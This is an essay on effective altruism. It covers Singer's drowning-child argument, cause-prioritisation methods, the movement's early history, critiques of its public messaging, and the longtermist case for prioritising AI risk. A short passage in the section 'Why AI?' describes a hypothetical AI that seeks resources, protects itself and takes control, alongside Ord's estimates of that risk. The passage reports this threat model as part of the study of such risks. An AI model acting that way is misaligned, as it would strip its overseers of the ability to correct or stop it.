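# Effective altruism and AI: from choosing charities to political advocacy

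## Effective altruism and how it ranks causes

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. The name also refers to the movement that formed around it in the late 2000s, mostly in Britain and the United States. Its early members compared charities that fight malaria or treat parasitic worms. Within about fifteen years, a large part of the movement was working to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It did this at first through grants and research, and later through think tanks, legislation and election spending.

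EA has no official definition. The closest is in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* by the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), a co-founder of the movement. The paper divides EA into an intellectual project, working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and a practical one, using the findings to improve the world. "Good" here means wellbeing, and everyone's wellbeing counts equally. MacAskill calls this a working assumption, open to revision, but as it stands the definition excludes saving a species for its own sake or treating compatriots as mattering more than foreigners.

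Impartiality of this kind means that how good an outcome is doesn't depend on who gets the benefit. Pummer and MacAskill (2019) explain in *Effective Altruism* that if Anya is badly off and Chloe is well off, the outcome would be exactly as good with their positions swapped. A donor can still give priority to the worse off, as long as that priority doesn't depend on who they are.

Effective altruists also compare options by what they achieve per dollar. Pummer and MacAskill cite an estimate of around $3,500 to prevent one death from malaria by handing out bednets, against the $9.5 million or so that the US government typically spends to save a life. If both figures are roughly right, a budget spent on bednets saves over 2,000 times as many people as the same budget spent at the US government's typical rate.

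Effective altruism differs from ordinary philanthropy mainly in leaving the choice of cause open. Many foundations start from their founder's attachment to an issue or a place. Effective altruists are supposed to work on whichever problem lets them do the most good, using the most effective means that don't violate moral constraints, such as those against lying or stealing. Critics have often complained that the movement ignores political change. MacAskill replies that lobbying and campaigning fit the definition of effective altruism on the same terms as distributing bednets, and that members were already doing such work.

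The definition does not specify how much anyone must give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted no such requirement in it. Yet when a 2017 survey asked 1,843 members whether they saw EA more as an opportunity or an obligation, 56.5 per cent chose duty or obligation. The sample was self-selected and respondents could not answer "both", so the figure is only suggestive, but it fits the movement's intellectual origins.

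### The drowning child and the randomised trial

In November 1971 war, a cyclone and poverty had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors of every kind had given about £65 million. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries were doing wrong by not giving more. The argument runs like this:

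1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to famine relief, affluent people can prevent such suffering, and what they would give up (new clothes bought for their looks, say) matters far less.
4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

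The argument depends almost entirely on its second step, which Singer supports with an example. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death. For the refugees, Singer needs only a weaker principle, that we ought to prevent something *very* bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

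Even the weaker version is radical, because it makes no allowance for distance or for other people's inaction. A child ten thousand miles away has the same claim to our help as a neighbour's child. The walker would still have to help if other onlookers at the pond did nothing. Singer also considers a donor who reasons that no one owes more than £5, because £5 from everyone would be enough. This reasoning fails because not everyone gives £5.

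The usual objection is that this asks too much. The *Study Guide* to the essay at utilitarianism.net lists "repeatability" among the objections, since someone at the pond has to make only one rescue, while someone responding to world poverty has to make another as soon as the first is over. On the stronger principle, donors would have to keep giving until the next gift hurt them as much as it helped the recipient. Singer accepts this and thinks it counts against our ordinary standards, but many readers will see it as a reason to doubt step two. MacAskill's definition avoids this dispute, because anyone who wants to give even a little can still ask where it would do the most good.

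Step three is an empirical claim, and in 1972 Singer could support it with little more than the judgement of expert observers sent by relief agencies. Better evidence came from development economics. In the mid-1990s Michael Kremer and colleagues began running randomised trials in schools in western Kenya. Schools with more textbooks may also have richer parents, so comparing them directly with other schools is misleading. If a lottery decides which schools receive the books, the groups start out the same on average, and a later gap in test scores can be credited to the books.

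The results were often disappointing. Neither extra textbooks nor free school meals made any difference to what pupils learned, according to *Research to help the world's poor* (2019), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote when Kremer, Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo won the economics prize. Price mattered a great deal. When deworming pills were free, 75 per cent of parents gave them to their children, but when the pills cost less than a dollar, 18 per cent did.

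One Indian trial shows why cost per result is a better guide than total cost. In villages without the programme, 6 per cent of children were fully immunised. Mobile clinics with reliable staff raised this to 18 per cent, and adding a bag of lentils for each family that vaccinated its children raised it to 39 per cent. The lentils added to the total cost, but they brought in many more families, which spread the clinics' high fixed costs and cut the cost per vaccination from $56 to $28.

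Trials suit only some kinds of work. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel worried that a preference for trial evidence had led the movement to overlook activities such as campaigning, which nobody can randomise across villages. MacAskill replies that effective altruists use "scientific" broadly, to include surveys, models and careful argument, and gives the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as an example of a question no trial could settle. That seems a fair reply, but the further the movement goes from pills and bednets, the more its conclusions rest on judgement.

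### Three tests for a cause

Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problems, such as malaria or AI risk, to decide which deserves the next unit of money or work. In a 2012 post, *Strategic Cause Selection*, the team that became the movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy, guessed that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from their choice of cause.

The standard method uses three tests. *Importance* is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. *Tractability* is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. *Neglectedness* is how little others already spend on it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which says "scale" and "solvability" for the first two, defines them so that they multiply. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* and a critical essay, *Against neglectedness*, both set out the terms,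 which come to this:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When the three factors are multiplied, the middle quantities cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. An extra $1 million increases funding by 10% in a field that spends $10 million a year, but by only 0.01% in a field that spends $10 billion.

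Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish as more resources go into a problem. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* estimates that wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved a life for about $300 in the 2000s, in 2025 dollars. Large funders have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. But a problem may be neglected because nobody can do much about it, and *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

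Many projects will probably fail but would do enormous good if they succeeded. To score them, effective altruists use *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this rule, a 10 per cent chance of solving an entire problem scores the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. 80,000 Hours calls this a good approximation but concedes that someone averse to risk might not value the two equally.

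An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered. Comparing such risks with disease requires a judgement about how much reducing each is worth. 80,000 Hours published a scoring table that gives the same score to cutting the risk of extinction by 1 per cent as to saving a billion years of healthy life each year. The organisation describes such trade-offs as extremely uncertain and sensitive to a person's values.

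### A worked comparison

Suppose a donor can spend $1 million either on treating a worm infection with existing pills or on research into a vaccine against a virus. The research will either end the viral disease or achieve nothing. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Worm treatment | Vaccine research |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained if the whole problem is solved | 20 million | 50 million |
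| Present spending per year | $500 million | $25 million |
| Effect of doubling that spending | solves 10% of the problem | 1% chance of solving all of it |
| Increase in resources from $1 million | 0.2% | 4% |
| Expected share of the problem solved | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Expected healthy years from $1 million | 4,000 | 20,000 |

The fifth row assumes that a 1 per cent increase in spending achieves a hundredth of what a doubling would. Diminishing returns would raise both results by about the same factor, so the ranking would not change.

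Vaccine research has five times the expected benefit of worm treatment, even though the donor's million buys only a 1 in 2,500 chance of a vaccine. If doubling the budget gave a 1 in 1,000 chance of success instead of 1 in 100, the expected gain would drop to 2,000 healthy years, half that of worm treatment. The two options break even at 1 in 500. Experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of five about the odds of inventing a new vaccine, and they couldn't run a trial to find out who was right.

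80,000 Hours gives a similar warning about its own scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when one problem comes out about a hundred times better than another, and treats much smaller differences as close calls. By that standard, the invented example is a close call. A problem's score also depends on how broadly it is defined. "Malaria" will look better than "global health" simply because it leaves out the less promising diseases.

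Real cases can be just as uncertain and still be useful. Emily Oehlsen's *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024) describes how Open Philanthropy, where she was managing director, assessed lead poisoning. Estimates of annual deaths ran from about 900,000 to 5.5 million. Lead looks like a good cause at either end of that range, partly because philanthropic spending on it was only $10–15 million a year, while malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, received roughly $2.5 billion in philanthropy and aid. There were also signs that cheap measures could reduce lead poisoning. In Bangladesh, where traders had been brightening turmeric with lead chromate, market testing and fines cut the share of contaminated samples from 47 per cent in 2019 to zero in 2021.

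Oehlsen treats the three tests as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness when nobody can estimate it directly, and says that tractability is usually the hardest to judge. Her employer, now called Coefficient Giving, has since changed the weights. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, it says it puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, because problems that look hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. This change favours very large problems with no proven remedy.

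Gabriel's deeper objection is that adding up benefits ignores fairness. One programme might lift literate men in cities out of poverty, while another helps illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who are poorer and harder to reach. If the first produces more total welfare, the method ranks it higher, and will keep ranking similar programmes higher. Open Philanthropy's formula for income partly answers this objection, because it values a dollar for someone living on $500 a year at a hundred times a dollar for someone on $50,000. But it gives no extra weight to people because they are expensive to help. Gabriel suggests giving extra weight to the worst off. The three tests could include this, but someone would have to choose the weight.

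### The main organisations

Many of effective altruism's central organisations were founded between 2009 and 2012, according to *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site. The page lists GiveWell, which is slightly older, among the movement's precursors.

- GiveWell (2007) researches charities that help people in extreme poverty and recommends the most cost-effective.
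- Giving What We Can (2009) asks its members to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income.
- 80,000 Hours (2011) advises people on careers that do good.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism (2011) began as an umbrella body for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours; seventeen people voted on its name, which then spread to the movement.
- Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and is the main funder of EA causes, with money chiefly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna; it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.
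- The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, studied existential risk.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on the dangers of advanced AI.
- LessWrong is the main forum of the "rationality" community, which overlaps heavily with EA and took up AI risk early.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours start work; the movement gets its name |
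| 2014 | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* draws many members towards AI safety |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes risks from advanced AI a priority |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy makes a grant to OpenAI |
| 2019–2024 | EA money supports AI policy fellowships and think tanks in Washington |
| May 2022 | Carrick Flynn loses a Democratic congressional primary in Oregon |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major EA donor, goes bankrupt |
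| 2023 | Researchers issue public warnings about AI; Britain hosts an AI safety summit; OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within days |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047 |
| 2025–2026 | The Trump administration campaigns against effective altruism, and the fight over state AI laws continues |
| November 2026 | US midterm elections, with AI money on opposing sides |

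## The movement's early forms, 2006 to 2015

The effective altruism movement formed between the beginning of 2008 and 2012, according to *When Did EA Start?* (2023) by Jeff Kaufman, an early member. He writes that no single event marks its start because so many strands went into it. In New York, some people in finance wanted to know which charities deserved their money. In Oxford, a few philosophers were taking Singer's argument literally. On a handful of blogs and forums, people who argued about utilitarianism mixed with people who expected superhuman AI and feared it.

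### New York, Oxford and the internet

GiveWell grew out of an informal group of finance colleagues who looked for the best charities and found that good data often didn't exist. In 2007 two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, began doing the research full time with funding from other members of the group. Karnofsky disliked it when people called effective altruists selfless. On GiveWell's blog he wrote that what excited him was finding causes that others had under-invested in, and that this excitement drove the all-nighters that got the organisation started. That motive could apply to causes beyond global health, but according to the EA Forum's history, GiveWell funded nothing outside global health and development until 2014.

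When the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued about politics and ethics as an undergraduate, friends would ask why, if he believed all that, he didn't just give his money to people starving in Africa. They meant to show that his position was absurd, but he slowly came to think the suggestion was sensible. The Fred Hollows Foundation, an eye-care charity, could cure someone of blindness for around £24. Ord calculated that if he worked as a professor and kept living like a student, he could have a good life and still pay for about 42,000 cures over his career.

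The calculation implies that Ord would give away about £1 million. The argument doesn't depend on the exact price, since he could still have cured more than 10,000 people at four times the cost.

Ord announced Giving What We Can on a utilitarian web forum called Felicifia in 2007, as Mollie Gleiberman recounts in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023). He formally launched it in November 2009 with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Members pledged 10 per cent of their income to whichever organisations could best use it to fight poverty in developing countries. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and pledged $21 million, an average of roughly $330,000 each. In 2010 Nick Beckstead and two other philosophy students opened the first American chapter, at Rutgers University.

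In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd began a careers project called High Impact Careers. A discussion on Felicifia later led to a catchier name, 80,000 Hours, which refers to the time a person spends at work over a lifetime. The project's best-known early idea was *earning to give*, taking a well-paid job, in banking for instance, to donate much of the income. A banker who pays the salaries of several charity workers may do more good than he would as a charity worker himself. The philosopher Peter Unger had proposed this in 1996, and Brian Tomasik, a prominent figure on Felicifia, took it up in a 2006 essay called "Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money".

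Several later leaders of the movement posted on Felicifia, including Ord, MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its users compared causes with little regard for convention. In *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks* (2011), a user called Recumbent described the results of seven years of spare-time searching. Recumbent had begun with climate change, then found that work on global poverty helped people about a hundred times more cheaply, and had recently become interested in existential risks. In another thread, *Why people give to developing-world charities*, one user had decided to give nothing for now and build up resources instead, while another asked about charities for animals.

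The worry about AI came mainly from the "rationalists", who used the group blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to discuss how to think clearly and how thinking goes wrong. Their most influential writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The "Singularity" is the moment when artificial intelligence equals or overtakes human intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose goals differed from ours could end humanity and that hardly anyone was working to prevent it, which in the terms of cause prioritisation made the problem enormous and neglected.

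Rationalists and charity evaluators therefore reasoned in much the same way, though one group studied a hypothetical machine and the other studied deworming trials. The AI side was the first to count lives saved. Gleiberman traces its appeals to donors back to 2002, five years before GiveWell was founded. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, were already claiming then that their projects saved the most lives per dollar.

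### A name and a summit

By the summer of 2011 the Oxford groups wanted to hire staff, so they needed to register a charity under an umbrella name. They also needed a word for themselves. MacAskill was tired of the usual one, "super-hardcore do-gooder". In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* he describes the search for a name as painfully long. The directors collected suggestions and split them into parts, so that people could combine an adjective ("hardcore", "optimal", "evidence-based") with a noun ("do-gooder", "utilitarian", "benetarian") and a word for a group.

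The shortlist had fifteen names, among them the Effective Utilitarian Community, the Alliance for Rational Compassion and the Big Visions Network. Michelle Hutchinson, one of the first planned employees, preferred "rational altruism". The people from Leverage Research, a Californian group, wanted "strategic altruism", and MacAskill pushed for "effective altruism". The seventeen voters chose the Centre for Effective Altruism by a clear margin. MacAskill dates the vote to 5 December 2011 in one account and to 3 December in a later chapter on the definition of effective altruism.

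The voters hadn't planned for the name to spread widely. The Centre was supposed to be a legal entity with no public presence, and MacAskill thought the idea was too abstract to catch on. Mark Lee, another voter, disagreed and turned out to be right. In March 2012 Kaufman was still asking for suggestions in a post called *A Name for a Movement?*. He listed "Optimal Philanthropy" and "Efficient Charity" among the candidates and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By the end of February 2013 he had added that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism". MacAskill thinks that Singer's TED talk, which went online that May, made the name stick.

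Readers of MacAskill's history pointed out earlier uses of the phrase in the comments. Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" in 2007. In January 2003, eight years before the vote in Oxford, a page headed "EffectiveAltruism" had appeared on the wiki of SL4, an online community interested in the Singularity. Its author praised people who give $1,000 to an AIDS foundation but ranked AI above disease, arguing that work on the Singularity would do greater and more lasting good. It is unclear whether any of the seventeen voters had seen these uses, and Yudkowsky declined credit for coining the term.

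By late 2012 members of the different groups were talking regularly. *Notes from Online Optimal Philanthropy Meetup* records one such call, in October. The participants included Kaufman, who was earning to give; Peter Hurford, who had joined Giving What We Can; Beckstead, who was writing about population ethics and existential risk; and an organiser from the Toronto LessWrong group. Another participant, a mathematician from Berkeley who taught rationality classes, couldn't decide between existential risk and malaria nets.

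The first Effective Altruism Summit followed in the summer of 2013. Leverage Research organised the seven-day event in the San Francisco Bay Area. Staff came from GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and The Life You Can Save, an anti-poverty group named after a book by Singer. The rationalist groups MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, also took part. So did an animal charity and the High Impact Network, which set up student groups. The keynote speakers were Singer, Karnofsky, the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later became a major funder of work on existential risk.

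The movement continued to bring together people working on different causes. Speakers at Good Done Right, a 2014 conference in Oxford, included Rachel Glennerster, a development economist who runs randomised trials, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had done most to define existential risk. In 2015 Singer, MacAskill and the animal advocate Nick Cooney each published a book introducing the movement to the public.

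### Was AI there from the start?

Most people who heard of effective altruism in those years heard about bednets. When MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book about the very long term, in 2022, many journalists saw the movement's concern with AI as a recent change of direction. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, disagreed. She thought the AI agenda had been in the movement from the start, "hidden in plain sight".

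Gleiberman spent four years observing the movement online without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them for the paper. About a quarter of those came from the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia. The rest included archived web pages, tax forms, grant databases and members' personal blogs. She chose not to interview members because she expected them to be less candid with a researcher than with one another.

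Gleiberman distinguishes *public-facing* EA, which was about giving to the global poor, from *core* EA, which was about existential risk, above all from AI. She argues that a vocabulary vague enough to serve both held them together. A newcomer would take "impartiality" to mean that a child's life matters equally wherever they are born. To core members it meant, more importantly, that a life matters equally *whenever* it begins, so the huge number of people who might live in the future should come first. "Doing good" and "the world's most pressing problems" could also be read in both ways. Someone could accept these terms in their first sense and be led gradually to the second.

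Gleiberman finds the same progression in the "funnel model", which the Centre for Effective Altruism published in 2018. The Centre sorted people into an audience, followers, participants, contributors and a core, with leaders in the middle, and wanted to move people inwards. She reads the wide mouth of the funnel as giving to charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, and the narrow end as a career in AI safety or in building the movement.

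Several founders were interested in both global poverty and humanity's long-term future. Ord had been collaborating with Bostrom since 2004 and was working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he thought of Giving What We Can, whose first logo Bostrom helped to make. Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with showing him how to compare charities using public health measures, argued in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives. Beckstead talked to the press about global poverty while writing a thesis on the far future.

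None of this proves a strategy, since a person can care about two things, but some of the other messages Gleiberman found come closer. In 2011 a high-school student on Felicifia remarked that High Impact Careers only talked about "lives saved". A leader of Giving What We Can, posting as Utilitymonster, replied that this was exactly right, and that the public face should be about lives saved while "hardcore members" heard about existential risk. Utilitymonster added that money could go to existential risk later if an excellent opportunity came up. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of EA only for drawing people towards "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

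In June 2012, MacAskill wrote on Felicifia that new effective altruists tended to begin with poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". Gleiberman reads this as approval, which seems right. But MacAskill was describing what happened to people who heard the arguments, which is as consistent with honest persuasion as with luring people in.

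Some members felt lured in. A former employee of an EA organisation complained anonymously in 2017 of hearing colleagues say, with a wink, that global poverty was just what got people in the door. Sam Hilton, who had organised local groups, reported worries about a "bait-and-switch", in which people came for help working out how to do good and found the answer already settled. Even Jan Kulveit, who was happy to put AI first, said in 2018 that the gap between the movement's public material and what its core members believed had made him uneasy. The blogger Ozy Brennan pointed out that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductory articles about global poverty.

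The reply is that people changed their minds, and did so publicly. On an open forum, Recumbent explained the move from climate change to poverty to existential risk. One member Gleiberman quotes joined because of GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept the arguments about the long term, but "never felt duped", because being willing to switch causes was the point of effective altruism. Gleiberman also grants that those who switched did so from conviction. The AI agenda wasn't secret either, since she did all her research on public pages. Still, someone who had just watched a TED talk was unlikely to look at Felicifia.

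MacAskill was also open about public image. In *Where I'm giving and why*, posted on the movement's own forum, he explained that his donations partly represented the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he used about half of them to show support for effective organisations outside the core community, including the Against Malaria Foundation and Deworm the World. His poverty donations were therefore partly a signal, much as Gleiberman would expect. He also considered giving to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He judged that this would be better than giving to the Centre for Effective Altruism if he had more to give, perhaps $70,000, and knew that the position the Cambridge centre wanted to fill would otherwise go unfunded.

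Her account fits less well with the people who did not shift their focus to AI. GiveWell kept recommending global health charities, and in 2012 Karnofsky publicly criticised the Singularity Institute as a place to donate. As late as 2013, Singer seems to have taken the talk of AI for a thought experiment, though Gleiberman notes Singer's growing alarm since 2019. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, global poverty was the most popular cause. Members' three favourite charities were all GiveWell recommendations, and MIRI came fourth.

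The Centre's own spending also suggests that poverty was not just a front, since a lot of its scarce money went to work on poverty. MacAskill set out the spending in *Responses to questions on donating to 80k, GWWC, EAA and LYCS* (2012). The Centre then contained four organisations: 80,000 Hours, which was open to any cause, Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, which worked on poverty, and Effective Animal Activism. Their basic budgets from April 2012 to the end of 2013 came to about £287,000, and staff started on £18,000 a year. Nothing in the Centre was devoted to existential risk, though MacAskill thought it "not unlikely" that something would be, if people wanted it.

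The funnel also can't show what the founders or anyone else intended in 2007 or 2011, because it dates from 2018, two years after Open Philanthropy had openly made AI a priority. Of the messages from before 2013 that Gleiberman quotes, only Utilitymonster's recommends telling the public one thing and insiders another.

A change of heart doesn't explain that message, though, or Alexander's advice to keep quiet, because people who have simply been persuaded have no reason to hide it. The message is also hard to reconcile with MacAskill's later recollections. In 2022 he said he had tried to write the case for longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, that would have convinced him a decade earlier. But at that time he was telling Felicifia users, with evident approval, how often such arguments convinced people.

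The two halves of the movement seem to have had different histories. Several of the Oxford founders took existential risk seriously from the beginning, while GiveWell's founders came to that view later or not at all. Some members who thought AI mattered more than malaria chose to talk about malaria because it was easier to explain. That was misleading, and other members said so. The EA Forum post *Why long-run focused effective altruism is more common sense* recommended giving newcomers a range of examples from the outset, including global catastrophic risks alongside global health. By 2019 an official guide for local groups warned organisers that introducing only the popular causes could feel like a bait-and-switch.

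### Charity or politics?

Academics in these years mostly treated effective altruism as a movement about aid, and debated whether private giving was the right response to poverty at all. In a 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* in the *London Review of Books*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued that MacAskill took the world's institutions as given and asked what one person could do at the margin. In her view, this left out the trade rules, debt, war and exploitation that keep people poor. She called effective altruism a conservative movement because accepting the existing order tends to leave it in place.

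Earning to give illustrates the worry. A banker who donates half their salary may save many lives, but if the bank's business helps keep poor countries poor, that harm should be counted too. Nobody has a good estimate of it, while the donations are easy to count, so people tend to base their judgment on the donations.

The political scientist Emily Clough, also writing in 2015, argued that when a charity runs a good clinic or school, the public one may get worse. The families most able to complain about the public service may leave it, so officials face less pressure to maintain it for everyone who remains. A trial that compares the charity's users with a control group can miss this effect. Clough's argument and Gabriel's worry about campaigning are both "institutional" criticisms, which Gleiberman sums up as the charge that effective altruists treat the symptoms of inequality and leave its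 causes alone, or even strengthen them.

Defenders, like MacAskill, held that effective altruists could in principle do political work whenever it would do the most good. In 2018 the philosopher Brian Berkey argued that critics must take one of two positions. If they accept that people should choose political work only when it does the most good, they agree with effective altruists. If they hold that people should pursue it even when it helps the poor less, their position is, he argued, hard to defend. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, replied to Srinivasan that a person deciding what to do can't decide what the state will do.

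Berkey's argument refutes the claim that effective altruism *must* ignore politics, but it doesn't show that the movement was considering politics fairly. The charities it promoted most heavily in 2015 distributed nets, pills and cash. Researchers could test all of these, but they could only guess at the chance that a campaign would change a trade rule. Clough's objection is even harder to answer by argument alone, because it concerns side effects that the evaluators were not measuring.

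Gleiberman argues that this whole literature was about the wrong movement, because the critics mistook the public face for the real thing. This goes too far, since real donors gave to GiveWell's charities and their money had real effects, good or bad. But she is right that few of the critics noticed the interest in AI. Srinivasan was an exception.

The Oxford groups had more contact with government than the criticism suggested. Press coverage of Giving What We Can brought Ord invitations to speak to Britain's development secretary, 10 Downing Street and the World Health Organization. It also led to meetings between British officials and staff from the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, and the staff began drafting policy briefs on the risks of new technologies, including AI.

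## The argument for putting the far future first

The arguments that drew many effective altruists from bednets to existential risk start from the claims that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be an enormous number of them, and that what we do today can affect whether they live and how well. These claims are the basis of longtermism. *Strong longtermism* goes further and makes the long-term future the first priority. Applying these arguments to AI requires further claims about how large the danger is, when it will arrive and whether anyone can reduce it.

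The argument for putting the far future first is radical because of how many people could live then. Its premise, that future people matter, is an ordinary one. Someone who buries toxic waste does wrong if it poisons a child, and it makes little difference whether the child falls ill in ten years or in two hundred.

### From Bostrom to MacAskill

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that if each of the roughly ten trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives, and far more if minds could run on computers. He concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than building new technology as fast as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years and a few decades' delay hardly matters. By his reasoning, a utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing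 as possible, should accept a delay of over ten million years in return for cutting existential risk by one percentage point.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom showed that the argument could do without space travel. The sum goes like this:

1. Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, there is room for 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ future lives.
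2. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million.
3. Cutting the risk of extinction by that much saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, which is a hundred million.

These are expected lives, and the effort has only a one in a hundred million chance of changing anything. Bostrom repeated the calculation for a future of simulated minds, giving a 1 per cent chance to an estimate of 10⁵² lives. He calculated that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point was worth 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually multiply to 10³⁰, ten billion times as much, but either number supports the same conclusion.

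The moral idea came from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent everything humanity might still do. Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb, *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He wrote that altruism was too scarce to waste on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

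Nick Beckstead finished his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013), the same year. By then he was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just joined Bostrom's institute, according to the interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013). His thesis widened the argument beyond survival. He argued that the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years matters most. Preventing extinction changes that path, and a lasting shift in moral values or political institutions might change it too. One of his examples is the US constitution, which its drafters could easily have written differently and which is now hard to change.

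The argument led Beckstead to give much less importance to ending suffering on factory farms, because he believed that ending it would do little to shape the far future. Yet he said he didn't have "great confidence" in his thesis. He asked readers only to accept that it could well be true and deserved more thought.

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, then worked with MacAskill to make the case more rigorous. The first version of their paper, *The case for strong longtermism* (2019), covered "a wide class" of decisions. In the revised version, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) limit the claim to the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money meant for doing good and which career to choose. They argue that in those decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (from about a century onwards) and does most of its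 good then.

They also argue that people who aren't utilitarians should agree. Their argument requires only a moral theory that gives great weight to consequences when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. They deny that it would excuse atrocities, since there is nearly always another way to get a similar benefit. For example, they say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

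Two books took these ideas to general readers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord described the present as an unusually dangerous period because humanity can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned how to prevent that. He also estimated the probability of each main danger. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defended the weaker claim that the long term is *a* key priority, and paid more attention to how values persist. MacAskill argued that the abolition of slavery might never have happened, and worried that whoever controls advanced AI could make their own values permanent.

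### Why AI?

A committed longtermist could still spend a career tracking asteroids or improving schools. To put AI first, they have to believe that it poses a large risk, that the danger may come soon, and that money or work can reduce the risk.

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways in which AI could go permanently wrong. A system far more capable than any human might seek resources and protect itself to achieve its aims, and end up taking control. Or a dictator might get such a system first and use AI police and soldiers to make rebellion impossible, perhaps leaving power to a machine with the same ideology.

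In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. AI whose goals conflict with ours accounted for most of that, at 1 in 10. Ord gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. These are Ord's judgements, since nobody can measure such probabilities, and he wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The total also assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to protect itself. Without that effort, Ord thought the risk would be about twice as high.

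Ord returned to these figures in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), a talk in which he called them his "best guess" and gave no new ones. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, but he saw no clear direction for AI risk. Language models had been trained on a vast amount of text about human values, while the game-playing systems he had in mind when writing the book had learned nothing about them, but the world's largest companies were now racing one another. In a later interview with The Generalist, he still put the total at roughly one in six.

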